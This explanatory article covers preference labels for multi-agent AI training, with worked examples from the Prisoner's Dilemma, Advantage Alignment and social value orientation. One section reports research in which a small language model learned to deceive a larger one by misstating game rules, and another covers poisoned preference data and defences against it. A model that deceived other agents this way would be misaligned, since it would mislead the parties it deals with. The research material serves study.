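# Preference labels over joint outcomes when agents' payoffs depend on each other

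## Joint outcomes, preference labels and whose payoffs a label counts

A preference label is a record that a person, a program or a language model judged one of two outcomes better than the other. Developers of AI systems train on large numbers of these labels, mostly for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. Researchers developed the method for single systems, such as a simulated robot learning a backflip and, later, a chatbot answering one user. When several agents interact, an outcome can be good for some of them and bad for others, as when two agents negotiate a price for different owners or a dozen share the same pool of computing time.

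To rank joint outcomes, a labeller has to choose whose payoffs count and how to combine them. The labeller might consider only one agent's payoff, combine it with the others' payoffs at a fixed weight (psychologists call this weight social value orientation), add up everyone's payoffs, or consider only the lowest payoff.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A payoff is a number measuring how well an outcome serves one agent. A joint outcome is the result of all the agents' actions together, and it is described by a list of payoffs, one per agent. The standard small example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Agent 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

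| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

We can picture the prisoner's dilemma as a swap in which each agent holds something that the other values more. An agent cooperates by handing its item over and defects by keeping it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) has a version with two caps, and traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950.

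If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Agent 1 therefore gets more by defecting whatever agent 2 does, and the same is true for agent 2. So two agents that each pursue their own payoff both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer to get 3 each by cooperating.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measure how far a set of strategies is from equilibrium with the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. At mutual cooperation each agent could gain 2 by defecting, so the gap is 4. When agent 1 defects and agent 2 cooperates, only agent 2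 can gain by switching (from 0 to 1), so the gap is 1. At mutual defection the gap is 0. A small gap therefore doesn't show that an outcome is good, since both agents do worse at mutual defection than at mutual cooperation, which has the largest gap.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a mixed-motive game, one in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) places such games between purely cooperative games, in which all agents share one reward, and purely competitive games, in which the rewards sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. In the paper's football example, teammates who care only about winning are playing a cooperative game among themselves. If each also receives a bonus for goals scored, the motives become mixed, because a player may shoot when a pass would be better. If a rival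 manager offers a much larger sum to the first player to score an own goal, each player's financial interest directly conflicts with the team's interest.

### From a comparison to a trained agent

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used preference labels to train agents in simulated robotics tasks and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked which clip was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learned to score behaviour so that preferred clips received higher scores. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, which improves behaviour by trial and error, then adjusted the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to raise the predicted score. Contractors compared clips from the new policy, and the cycle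 repeated. The labels covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the same process for language models, except that developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, fit a reward model and optimise the language model against it.

Between the labels and the scores stands the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one outcome is a logistic function of the difference in reward. Write $r(x)$ for the reward of outcome $x$. The chance that a labeller picks $x$ over $y$ is then

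$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}.$$

If the two rewards are equal, the labeller picks each outcome half the time. The labeller picks the better outcome about 88% of the time when the rewards differ by 2, and about 95% when they differ by 3. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every reward changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings is used to predict who will win. They also allowed for a 10% chance that a human answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. This lowers the figure for a difference of 2 from 88% to about 84%.

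Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the current scores put $x$ ahead of $y$ by 2, the penalty is 0.13 for a label favoring $x$ and 2.13 for a label favoring $y$, so labels that contradict the scores have a strong effect on them.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the formula covers only preferences that are transitive and that a single number per outcome can express. A labeller who always adds up payoffs meets this condition, but a vote among the agents may not. Take three agents and three outcomes with payoffs A = (3, 1, 2), B = (2, 3, 1) and C = (1, 2, 3). If each agent votes for its own payoff, A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A, so no set of scores can reproduce the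 results.

The reward model is fitted only to the labellers' choices, not to the agents' payoffs. The standpoint from which the labellers chose therefore becomes the training goal, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

### One pair of outcomes, opposite labels

The table compares two joint outcomes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, one where both agents cooperate and one where agent 1 defects while agent 2 cooperates. The last column shows the result of the Bradley–Terry formula when the numbers in each row are used as rewards.

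| Standpoint | Both cooperate (3, 3) | Agent 1 defects on a cooperator (5, 0) | Better outcome | Chance of a label for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's payoff | 3 | 5 | Agent 1 defects | 12% |
| Agent 2's payoff | 3 | 0 | Both cooperate | 95% |
| Sum of payoffs | 6 | 5 | Both cooperate | 73% |
| Minimum payoff | 3 | 0 | Both cooperate | 95% |

The labellers agree on the facts, but labels based on agent 1's payoff train agent 1 to take advantage of a cooperator, while labels based on any of the other three standpoints train it not to.

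*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) derives two training datasets from one sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in which one player moves after the other. One dataset is for a purely self-interested agent, and the other is for an agent that puts equal weight on self-interest and moral concern. Each example describes the game and its payoffs, then works through the reasoning to the action that is best by that agent's utility function. Both datasets assume the same beliefs, so the utility function alone determines which action is recorded as correct. The examples are demonstrations for a model to imitate rather than comparisons, but preference labels would depend on the utility function in the same way.

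Two of the standpoints in the table, the sum and the minimum, also require more information than the dilemma itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the argument for defection needs only each player's ordering of its own payoffs, with no comparison between players. Taking a sum or a minimum assumes that a payoff of 3 represents the same amount of something for both agents. The sum also depends on the exact figures. If the payoff for defecting on a cooperator rises from 5 to 7, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma and both agents' rankings are unchanged, but that outcome now sums to 7, against 6 for mutual cooperation, and the label switches to defection.

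Mixing standpoints in one dataset causes a problem that is harder to notice. Suppose half the labels on this pair correctly follow agent 1's payoff and half correctly follow agent 2's. The best-fitting score difference is then zero, so the reward model rates the two outcomes as equally good, although no labeller holds that view. Lambert lists whether disagreement between labellers is noise or signal among the field's open questions. In this case it is signal, because it reflects the agents' different payoffs, but a single score per outcome cannot represent it.

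### Who labels, whose payoffs, which agents

Who issues a preference label, whose payoffs it counts and which agents train on it can vary independently, but discussions of preference training easily conflate the three.

Christiano and colleagues collected labels from human contractors and, for comparison, from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Language models now produce many labels too, largely because they are cheap. Lambert puts the cost of a comparison in 2026 at about a dollar or more for a human and less than a cent for a language model. Who the labeller is doesn't determine whose payoffs the label counts. A contractor with no stake in the game may have written instructions to judge by agent 1's payoff alone, while agent 1's own owner may prefer to rank by the sum of the payoffs. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic uses for its Claude models,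 a language model picks the better of two answers using a written principle, which could specify any standpoint. Labellers may not keep to the standpoint they are given, and Lambert leaves open whether paid workers follow their instructions or their own values.

A pair of outcomes can have a separate label for each agent's payoffs. Zhang and colleagues compare joint trajectories, which record the states and all the agents' actions, two at a time. Each agent has its own label for the pair, generated by a Bradley–Terry model of that agent's reward. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) keeps this format and writes each label as +1 or −1. The pair in the table, with mutual cooperation listed first, would most likely get −1 for agent 1 and +1 for agent 2. These labels are consistent because each informs a different agent's reward function.

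Zhang and colleagues prove that, with separate labels for each agent, comparisons covering only equilibrium play are not enough to learn even an approximate Nash equilibrium, but comparisons that also cover every departure by a single agent are enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a dataset of only mutual defection contains no evidence that an agent's payoff drops from 1 to 0 if it alone switches to cooperating.

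The outcome also depends on which agents learn from which labels. Suppose agent 1 trains on labels that follow the sum of payoffs and agent 2 trains on labels that follow its own payoff. Agent 1 learns to cooperate even with a defector, because the payoffs then sum to 5 rather than 2. Agent 2 learns to defect, so agent 1 gets 0 and agent 2 gets 5. Each would have received 3 if both had trained on the sum, or 1 if both had trained on their own payoffs. A label that counts everyone's payoffs can therefore still produce an exploited agent if only one side trains on it. Training agent 1 on labels that follow agent 2's payoff would produce an agent that acts in agent 2's interest.

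### Where the standpoint stops mattering

When all the agents receive the same payoff, every standpoint leads to the same label. If the common payoff is $r$, the minimum is also $r$ and the sum over $n$ agents is $nr$, so each agent's payoff, the minimum and the sum all rank any two outcomes in the same order.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, train language-model agents to collaborate on writing, coding, tool use and travel planning. A human or AI annotator compares two joint trajectories by one shared reward, and all the agents train on the resulting labels, either through a reward model or by a method that adjusts their policies directly from the comparisons. Because the agents share the reward, the question of whose payoffs a label counts does not arise. But a single label for the whole team does not show what each agent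 contributed.

In pure competition between two agents, whenever one prefers an outcome, the other prefers the alternative. Their payoffs always sum to zero, so the sum cannot rank outcomes.

Mixed-motive games contain both sorts of comparison. Every standpoint in the table prefers 3, 3 to 1, 1, so a labeller who sees only that pair never has to choose a standpoint. But the Prisoner's Dilemma has four outcomes, which make six pairs, and this is the only one that both agents rank the same way. In each of the other five, whichever outcome the labeller prefers is better for one agent and worse for the other. A trainer who wants to be neutral has no obvious default. Du and colleagues point out that even "the collective good" may mean the sum of the rewards or the reward of the worst-off agent, and that training every agent on its own reward is unlikely to produce a good result for the group.

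## Labels that follow one agent's own payoff

Own-payoff labels rank joint outcomes by one agent's payoff alone. A labeller working from agent 1's standpoint marks outcome $x$ as better than $y$ whenever $u_1(x) > u_1(y)$, where $u_1(x)$ is agent 1's payoff in $x$. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agent 1's labels therefore put (5, 0) first, then (3, 3), (1, 1) and (0, 5).

Labels that follow one agent's own payoff can train it to bargain for its owner. Suppose a seller would accept any price above 60 and a buyer would pay up to 100. A price of 90 gives the seller a gain of 30 and the buyer a gain of 10, and a price of 70 gives the reverse. Both prices give a total gain of 40, so a labeller who sums payoffs has no reason to prefer either, and those labels don't train the agent to haggle. Labels based on the seller's payoff rank 90 above 70. They also rank 70 above no sale, which is worth 0 to the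 seller, so the agent can still learn to settle. The agents reach any compromise by negotiating, and the labeller doesn't have to decide beforehand what price would be fair.

The seller's labeller also avoids comparing the two parties' gains, and can rank prices without knowing what the buyer would pay.

Own-payoff labels don't reflect harm to others. A consistent labeller who follows agent 1's payoff rates (3, 3) and (3, 0) as a tie. If agent 1's payoff in the second outcome rises to 3.1, the labeller picks that outcome, even though agent 2 gets 0 instead of 3.

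A label given to a single agent does not necessarily follow that agent's own payoff. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026), for instance, each agent's teacher judges that agent's contribution to a shared goal.

### Learning an equilibrium from each agent's labels

Zhang and colleagues work out the theory for a trainer who wants to find a Nash equilibrium from a fixed dataset of comparisons, with own-payoff labels for every agent and no chance to try out new strategies. With a single agent, it is enough for the dataset to cover the best policy well, but they use two small games to prove that covering only the equilibrium is not enough with several agents. In each game, one player chooses top or bottom and wants a high number, while the other chooses left or right and wants a low one.

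| Outcome | Number in game 1 | Number in game 2 | In the dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, left | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Top, right | 1 | 0 | No |
| Bottom, left | 0 | 1 | No |
| Bottom, right | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

In game 1 the equilibrium is top-left. Switching to bottom would cut the first player's number from 0.5 to 0, and switching to right would raise it from 0.5 to 1, which the second player doesn't want. In game 2 the same reasoning gives bottom-right. The dataset contains both equilibria, but comparisons between them favor neither in both games, so the trainer cannot learn which game the agents are playing from any number of labels. Whatever strategies the trainer picks, the Nash gap is at least 0.5 in one of the games. If both players choose by tossing a coin, the gap is exactly 0.5 in each.

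Data that covers only the equilibrium doesn't show what happens when one agent departs from it and the others stay put. A dataset that also contains all of these departures has unilateral coverage, which is enough for Zhang and colleagues' method to find an approximate equilibrium. The method fits a range of plausible reward functions to each agent's labels. For every candidate set of strategies, it subtracts a low estimate of each agent's current payoff from a high estimate of what that agent could get by switching. It adds up these differences to get a cautious estimate of the Nash gap, then picks the candidate with the smallest estimate. Candidates with poorly covered departures get larger estimates because a profitable switch remains consistent with the data.

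Unilateral coverage requires far less data than covering every joint outcome. If five agents each choose once among ten actions, there are 100,000 joint outcomes, but only 46 match a given equilibrium or differ from it in one agent's action. But a trainer who doesn't yet know the equilibrium can't easily collect data around it.

The method is also too slow to run in practice, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so their experiments use a simpler one that trains the agents to raise the sum of their predicted rewards. The labels are simulated from the agents' true returns. The tasks are also cooperative. One was originally a game of tag between predators and prey, but the researchers fixed the prey's behaviour, which left the predators as a single team.

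Varied data helped most in Overcooked, where two agents prepare and serve dishes together. Agents trained on expert play alone scored about 3. The score was 35 when a quarter of the data was random play, and 222 when the dataset also included games that paired an expert with a weaker player. An equal mix that added games between weaker players reached 239. In a simpler task the mix made almost no difference, and in the tag game the share of expert play mattered more than variety. These results support collecting data on departures. But the scores are team returns, so they don't show whether the agents would reach an equilibrium when their own-payoff labels conflict.

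### When some of the labels are wrong

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* extends the theory to datasets that an attacker has tampered with. The attacker sees all the comparisons and can arbitrarily change the trajectories and labels in a fraction $\epsilon$ of them. The defence estimates each agent's rewards with a fitting procedure designed to tolerate corrupted samples, then looks for strategies with a small estimated Nash gap.

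How well this works depends on which strategies the data cover. If the data cover every strategy, the part of the error bound that comes from tampering grows roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$. With only unilateral coverage, it grows with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Reducing the tampered share $\epsilon$ from 4% to 1% therefore cuts that part of the bound to about a quarter in the first case, but only to a half in the second. Whether another method could improve on $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ is an open question.

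Both versions require an impractical search over joint strategies. A third version runs much faster because it only has to find a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this kind of equilibrium, a shared random draw can coordinate the agents' actions, and no agent would gain by ignoring the draw and committing to its own strategy. The paper has no experiments, so it is unknown how these methods perform on real labels.

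Data are corrupted in this sense when they no longer reflect the agents' payoffs. Labels that accurately follow one agent's own payoff therefore count as clean, no matter how selfish the behaviour they reward.

### Good and bad equilibria

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two comparisons are enough to identify mutual defection as an equilibrium. Agent 1 prefers (1, 1) to (0, 5), and agent 2 prefers (1, 1) to (5, 0). A dataset can therefore have full unilateral coverage without including mutual cooperation, (3, 3), and training on perfect labels would still lead to mutual defection. Relaxing the target to a coarse correlated equilibrium doesn't help, because an agent that sometimes cooperates could always gain by committing to defection.

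Agents that care only about their own payoffs can cooperate if the game is repeated. Suppose the game continues indefinitely and each round counts for a fraction $\delta$ of the one before. An agent playing tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's previous move, so two such agents get 3 in every round. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns 5 once and 1 from then on, which is worse than cooperating if $\delta$ is above 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5 and 0 alternately, which is worse than cooperating if $\delta$ is above 2/3. Two agents playing tit-for-tat are therefore in a Nash equilibrium if $\delta$ is above 2/3.

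Two agents that always defect are in equilibrium too. The Nash gap is zero in both cases, although each agent gets 3 a round in one pair and 1 in the other. Own-payoff labels are compatible with either result, so the agents' payoffs depend on which equilibrium training reaches.

### Language models trained on their own reward

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this with small Qwen, Llama and Gemma language models. Two copies of a model played each other for ten rounds, and training raised the probability of moves that earned a copy more than its average in comparable games.

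The agents trained on numeric payoffs from the games, not preference labels. Agents trained on own-payoff labels should face the same incentives, since a reward model fitted to enough accurate labels would rank outcomes as the payoffs do. But the speed and stability of training might differ, because a label comparing two whole games gives less detailed feedback than a payoff after every round.

The first of the three games was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the examples above. The researchers left out the game's name and called the moves A and B, so the models couldn't recall the standard advice.

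In the second game, Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both know all the values. They submit their demands at the same time. If the demands for an item exceed the supply, the agents receive shares of it in proportion to their demands.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation and private information. Each agent gets a hidden rock, paper or scissors hand. Each of the ten coins is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The agents send one message each, then submit their demands. Afterwards, both see the hands and demands.

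Trust-and-Split has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The averages here assume that the agents know who has the winning hand and that each wins half the time. If both always demand all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 in a winning round and 5 in a losing one, for an average of 27.5. If the loser instead lets the winner take all ten, each agent averages 50. An agent that always demands everything from a partner that yields when it loses averages 52.5, and the partner averages 25. An agent therefore earns slightly more by always demanding everything, whatever the other does, but if both do so, each earns nearly half less than it could.

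All the models ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they started with better results than greedy play gives and drifted towards defection. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play and then returned to it, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands but still demanded all the coins.

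Training against a fixed opponent led to deception. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one in Trust-and-Split, sometimes by misstating the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims, and in one transcript it reasoned about the arithmetic without considering that the other agent might be lying. A single training run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result. Both opponents were 2025 models set to low reasoning effort, so the experiment doesn't show that stronger models would accept the same false claims.

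Agents trained instead on the sum of both agents' rewards averaged 49.9 with each other in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum. Against agents trained on their own reward, they averaged 17.5 while their opponents averaged 50.6. They had learned to cooperate, but not to stop when the other agent took advantage of them.

### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues' solution is to keep each agent's own payoff as the goal but change how the agent learns from interacting with the other agent. They adapted a method that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues had developed for small neural networks (*Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, 2024).

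An agent's advantage in a round, $A_t$, measures how much better its action turned out for it than its average result from that point. Ordinary training makes agent 1's action more likely if $A^1_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment uses this quantity instead:

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k.$$

The sum measures how well agent 1 has done in earlier rounds, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. Multiplying the sum by $A^2_t$, agent 2's current advantage, makes actions that help agent 2 more likely if agent 1 has been doing well, and less likely if it has been doing badly. The strength of the effect depends on $\beta$.

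For example, let $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +3 for agent 2. Ordinary training discourages agent 1 from cooperating because its own advantage is negative. If agent 1's advantage in the only previous round was +2, the extra term is 0.9 × 3 × 1.8 = 4.86. The total is 3.86, and training encourages cooperation. If the previous advantage was −2, the total is −5.86, and training discourages cooperation more strongly than ordinary training does. Agents trained this way tend towards something like tit-for-tat.

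Duque and colleagues derive the extra term by assuming that agent 2 also pursues its own return and chooses actions with higher returns more often. Agent 1 can then encourage helpful behaviour by treating agent 2 well after it has helped and badly after it has done harm, so that helping brings agent 2 a higher return. Agent 2's payoff matters to agent 1 only as a means of influencing what agent 2 does.

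In a game played once, the formula's extra term is zero because there are no earlier rounds, so the agents learn to defect as usual. Duque and colleagues prove that the term is also zero at any Nash equilibrium. The term therefore can't move two agents out of constant defection once they have settled into it, so the method has to steer them elsewhere before then.

To use the method with language models, Piche and colleagues estimated advantages by comparing games that started from the same random conditions. They also had each agent play about half its games against earlier versions of itself. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split were as follows.

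| What the agent trained on | With its own kind | Against an own-reward agent | The own-reward agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Own reward with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Advantage Alignment gives up some of the gains of unconditional cooperation but avoids most of the exploitation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its agents cooperated with each other and lost only the first round to a constant defector. In Split No-Comm, they averaged 109.8 with each other, compared with 82.5 for two greedy agents. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent purely on its own reward against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because greedy play no longer earned it more reward.

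The agents were still self-interested. The cooperators trained on summed rewards never retaliated, so the agents had no reason to hold back against them. In Trust-and-Split, the agents earned 44.9 and the cooperators earned 37.1.

Training was also unreliable. Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play, which implies that the other six averaged about 46. The method failed with Olmo 3, another language model, which began producing malformed text in all three runs, but the researchers hadn't adjusted the settings for that model. Setting $\beta$ too high caused a different problem because the extra term is a product. Two negative advantages make it positive, so agents could increase it by doing badly themselves.

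Piche and colleagues tested only two-player games. Duque and colleagues had earlier applied the method to seven agents harvesting apples that stop growing back if the agents pick too many. Their best agent scored 1.63 on a scale where random play scores 0, and no other method scored above 0.94. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a formula for more than two agents, which sums the extra terms for all the other agents. The formula multiplies each other agent's current advantage by the same record of past advantages, so it doesn't distinguish the agent that caused a loss from the others.

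Advantage Alignment also needs the other agent's advantages during training, though not afterwards. With preference labels, this requires a reward model for each agent. A developer training both agents can build both models from a dataset with separate labels for each agent, but rival companies may not want to share theirs.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids this requirement. The agent observes the other agent's actions but only its own rewards. It predicts how the other will respond to each possible move, then estimates the other's payoff as what it would receive if their roles were reversed. One policy adds this estimate to the agent's own expected return and another subtracts it, and the agent switches between them depending on whether the other cooperates. In two-player social dilemmas,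 a single such agent led ordinary self-interested learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. The method requires both agents to have the same actions and the same basic incentives, although the sizes of their payoffs can differ. A Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition, but an agent whose owner wants books would learn little from its own payoffs about how much someone else values hats.

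## Social value orientation as a measure and as a weight

A labeller can give agent 2's payoff some weight, but less than agent 1's. Social value orientation (SVO) expresses the balance between the two as an angle. Psychologists measure this angle in people, and AI researchers choose one for the agents they train. A person's measured angle can be quite different from the angle that, used as a weight, would reproduce their choices, so the two are not interchangeable.

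### The ring and the slider measure

In 1973 Donald Griesinger and James Livingston proposed describing a person's choices between outcomes with a single parameter, the relative weight the person puts on their own and the other person's payoffs. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) represents the two weights as the cosine and sine of an angle θ, with the person's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. Only the person's own payoff counts at 0° (individualistic), both count equally at 45° (prosocial), and only the other's counts at 90° (altruistic). At −45° (competitive), taking a unit away from the other person is worth as much as gaining one.

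*Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced the slider measure, which represents each of these four types as a point on a circle centred at 50 for each person. The altruistic point gives 50 to oneself and 100 to the other, the prosocial point 85 and 85, the individualistic point 100 and 50, and the competitive point 85 and 15. Six lines connect the four points. Each line is one question, and respondents mark the allocation they like best along it. *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists nine allocations for each question. The last column below shows the choices of an invented respondent, with the respondent's own payoff first.

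| Question | One end | Other end | Respondent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 85, 85 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 68, 58 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 88, 63 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 93, 68 |

The respondent keeps 86.5 on average and gives 68.2. Subtracting 50 from each moves the origin to the centre of the circle, and the score is the angle from there:

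$$\text{SVO} = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{A}_{\text{other}} - 50}{\bar{A}_{\text{self}} - 50}\right) = \arctan\left(\frac{18.2}{36.5}\right) \approx 26.5^\circ.$$

Scores below −12.04° count as competitive, scores from −12.04° to 22.45° as individualistic, scores from 22.45° to 57.15° as prosocial, and scores above 57.15° as altruistic. The invented respondent is therefore prosocial.

The cut-offs are at unexpected angles because six questions can't produce every angle on the ring. A perfect altruist scores 61.39° instead of 90°, and a perfect competitor −16.26° instead of −45°. A perfect individualist can score anything from −7.82° to 7.82°, since the first question pays them 85 whatever they choose. Someone who always maximises the combined payoff can score anything from 37.09° to 52.91°, because every split on the fifth question adds up to 150. Murphy and colleagues put each cut-off halfway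 between neighbouring types, so 22.45° is the midpoint of 7.82° and 37.09°.

The scores are fairly stable. Of 46 people who took the test twice, a week apart, 41 were placed in the same category both times, and the correlation between their two angles was 0.915. On the older ring measure, which uses 24 choices, the correlation was 0.599. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* also found the slider the most reliable of three measures, but reports that the slider sorts random answers unevenly into the categories. For instance, someone who picks the middle option on every question scores 22.9° and is narrowly classified as prosocial.

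### From an angle to a label

To turn an angle into a label, a labeller working from agent 1's standpoint scores each joint outcome $x$ by

$$S_\theta(x) = \cos\theta \; u_1(x) + \sin\theta \; u_2(x)$$

and prefers the outcome with the higher score. At 0° the rule gives own-payoff labels. Dividing the score by cos θ leaves the ranking unchanged (for angles below 90°) and gives a form that economists use, own payoff plus α times the other's, which *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) attributes to Ledyard. The weight α is tan θ, so at 25° a unit for agent 2 is worth 0.47 of a unit for agent 1.

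The table applies the rule to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Angle | Both cooperate (3, 3) | Agent 1 defects on a cooperator (5, 0) | Agent 1 cooperates with a defector (0, 5) | Both defect (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −45° | 0 | 3.54 | −3.54 | 0 |
| 0° | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 25° | 3.99 | 4.53 | 2.11 | 1.33 |
| 45° | 4.24 | 3.54 | 3.54 | 1.41 |
| 90° | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

If agent 2 defects, agent 1 can cooperate for (0, 5) or defect for (1, 1). Cooperating scores higher when 5 sin θ > cos θ + sin θ, which means tan θ > 1/4, or an angle above about 14.0°. If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 can cooperate for (3, 3) or defect for (5, 0). Cooperating then scores higher when 3 cos θ + 3 sin θ > 5 cos θ, which means tan θ > 2/3, or an angle above about 33.7°.

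A labeller at 25° is between the two thresholds, and so prefers agent 1 to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. Agent 1 gives up only 1 by cooperating with a defector, and agent 2 gains 4. Cooperating with a cooperator means giving up 2, and agent 2 gains only 3. Two agents trained at 25° would therefore be playing a different game, usually called Chicken, in which each does best by doing the opposite of the other. If neither randomises, the only stable outcomes are the two in which one agent gets 5 and the other gets 0. Modest concern for others can thus lead to one agent exploiting the other instead of both defecting.

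Labels at 25° would also be noisy. The scores for (3, 3) and (5, 0) differ by only 0.54, so under the Bradley–Terry model the labeller would pick exploitation 63% of the time and cooperation 37%.

The switching angles depend on the payoffs. If the payoff for defecting on a cooperator is 7 instead of 5, a labeller prefers mutual cooperation only if their angle is above 53.1°.

With more than two agents, researchers usually replace $u_2$ with the average payoff of the others. In a group of five, an angle of 45° gives agent 1's payoff as much weight as the other four payoffs combined. Ranking outcomes by the sum of all five payoffs requires an angle of about 76°, where the tangent is 4.

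In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues trained agents on this weighted reward in a game with the same four payoffs. The agents walked around a small map collecting "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and when two met, their payoffs depended on the mix each carried. Four agents trained together, at angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. All four angles are outside the range from 14.0° to 33.7°, so at each one the rule favours the same action whatever the other agent does. The agents did learn unconditional strategies, and those with higher angles cooperated more.

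The researchers then trained a selfish newcomer to play against these four. It learned to defect against everyone, since none of the four changed its behaviour in response. In a Stag Hunt, where cooperating with a cooperator gives the highest payoff, a newcomer trained the same way learned to cooperate with cooperators and mostly defect against defectors.

### Why a slider score is not a weight

The invented respondent scored 26.5°, but no single weight reproduces the answers. Someone who weights their own payoff by cos θ and the other person's by sin θ always prefers one end of a line of splits, unless every split on it scores the same. The respondent chose splits in the middle of three lines. A single weight could explain those choices only if all the splits on each line scored the same, and that happens at a different angle for each line.

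Even people who do follow the rule rarely score their own weight. Applying it to the six questions gives the following scores.

| True weight | Slider score |
|---|---|
| Above 0° and below about 22.4° | 7.82° |
| About 22.4° to 23.2° | 28.6° |
| About 23.2° to 45° | 37.09° |

A person whose true weight is 25° would therefore score 37.09°. A developer who used that score as the weight would produce labels that favor mutual cooperation, although the person would prefer to exploit a cooperator. A score of 7.82°, the most common in Murphy and colleagues' sample, fits both a person at 5°, who would defect against a defector, and a person at 20°, who would cooperate with one.

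Behaviour also depends on more than the weight. When 100 people took the slider test and then played a single anonymous Prisoner's Dilemma for money, the correlation between their angle and their choice was 0.239, so the angle accounted for about 6% of the variation in choices. One reason may be that players had to guess what the other would do in the game, but not in the slider test. People may also care more about some partners than others, and Ackermann, Fleiss and Murphy (2013) study how social preferences change with the other person's type. The score is even less stable for language models. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* that it shifted with the type of prompt and the order of the options.

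To estimate a labeller's weight, a developer could instead ask them to choose between pairs of outcomes whose switching angles are spread across the relevant range. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the pairs with switching angles of 14.0° and 33.7° would be enough to predict how a consistent labeller ranks cooperation against defection.

### Rewarding an agent for matching an angle

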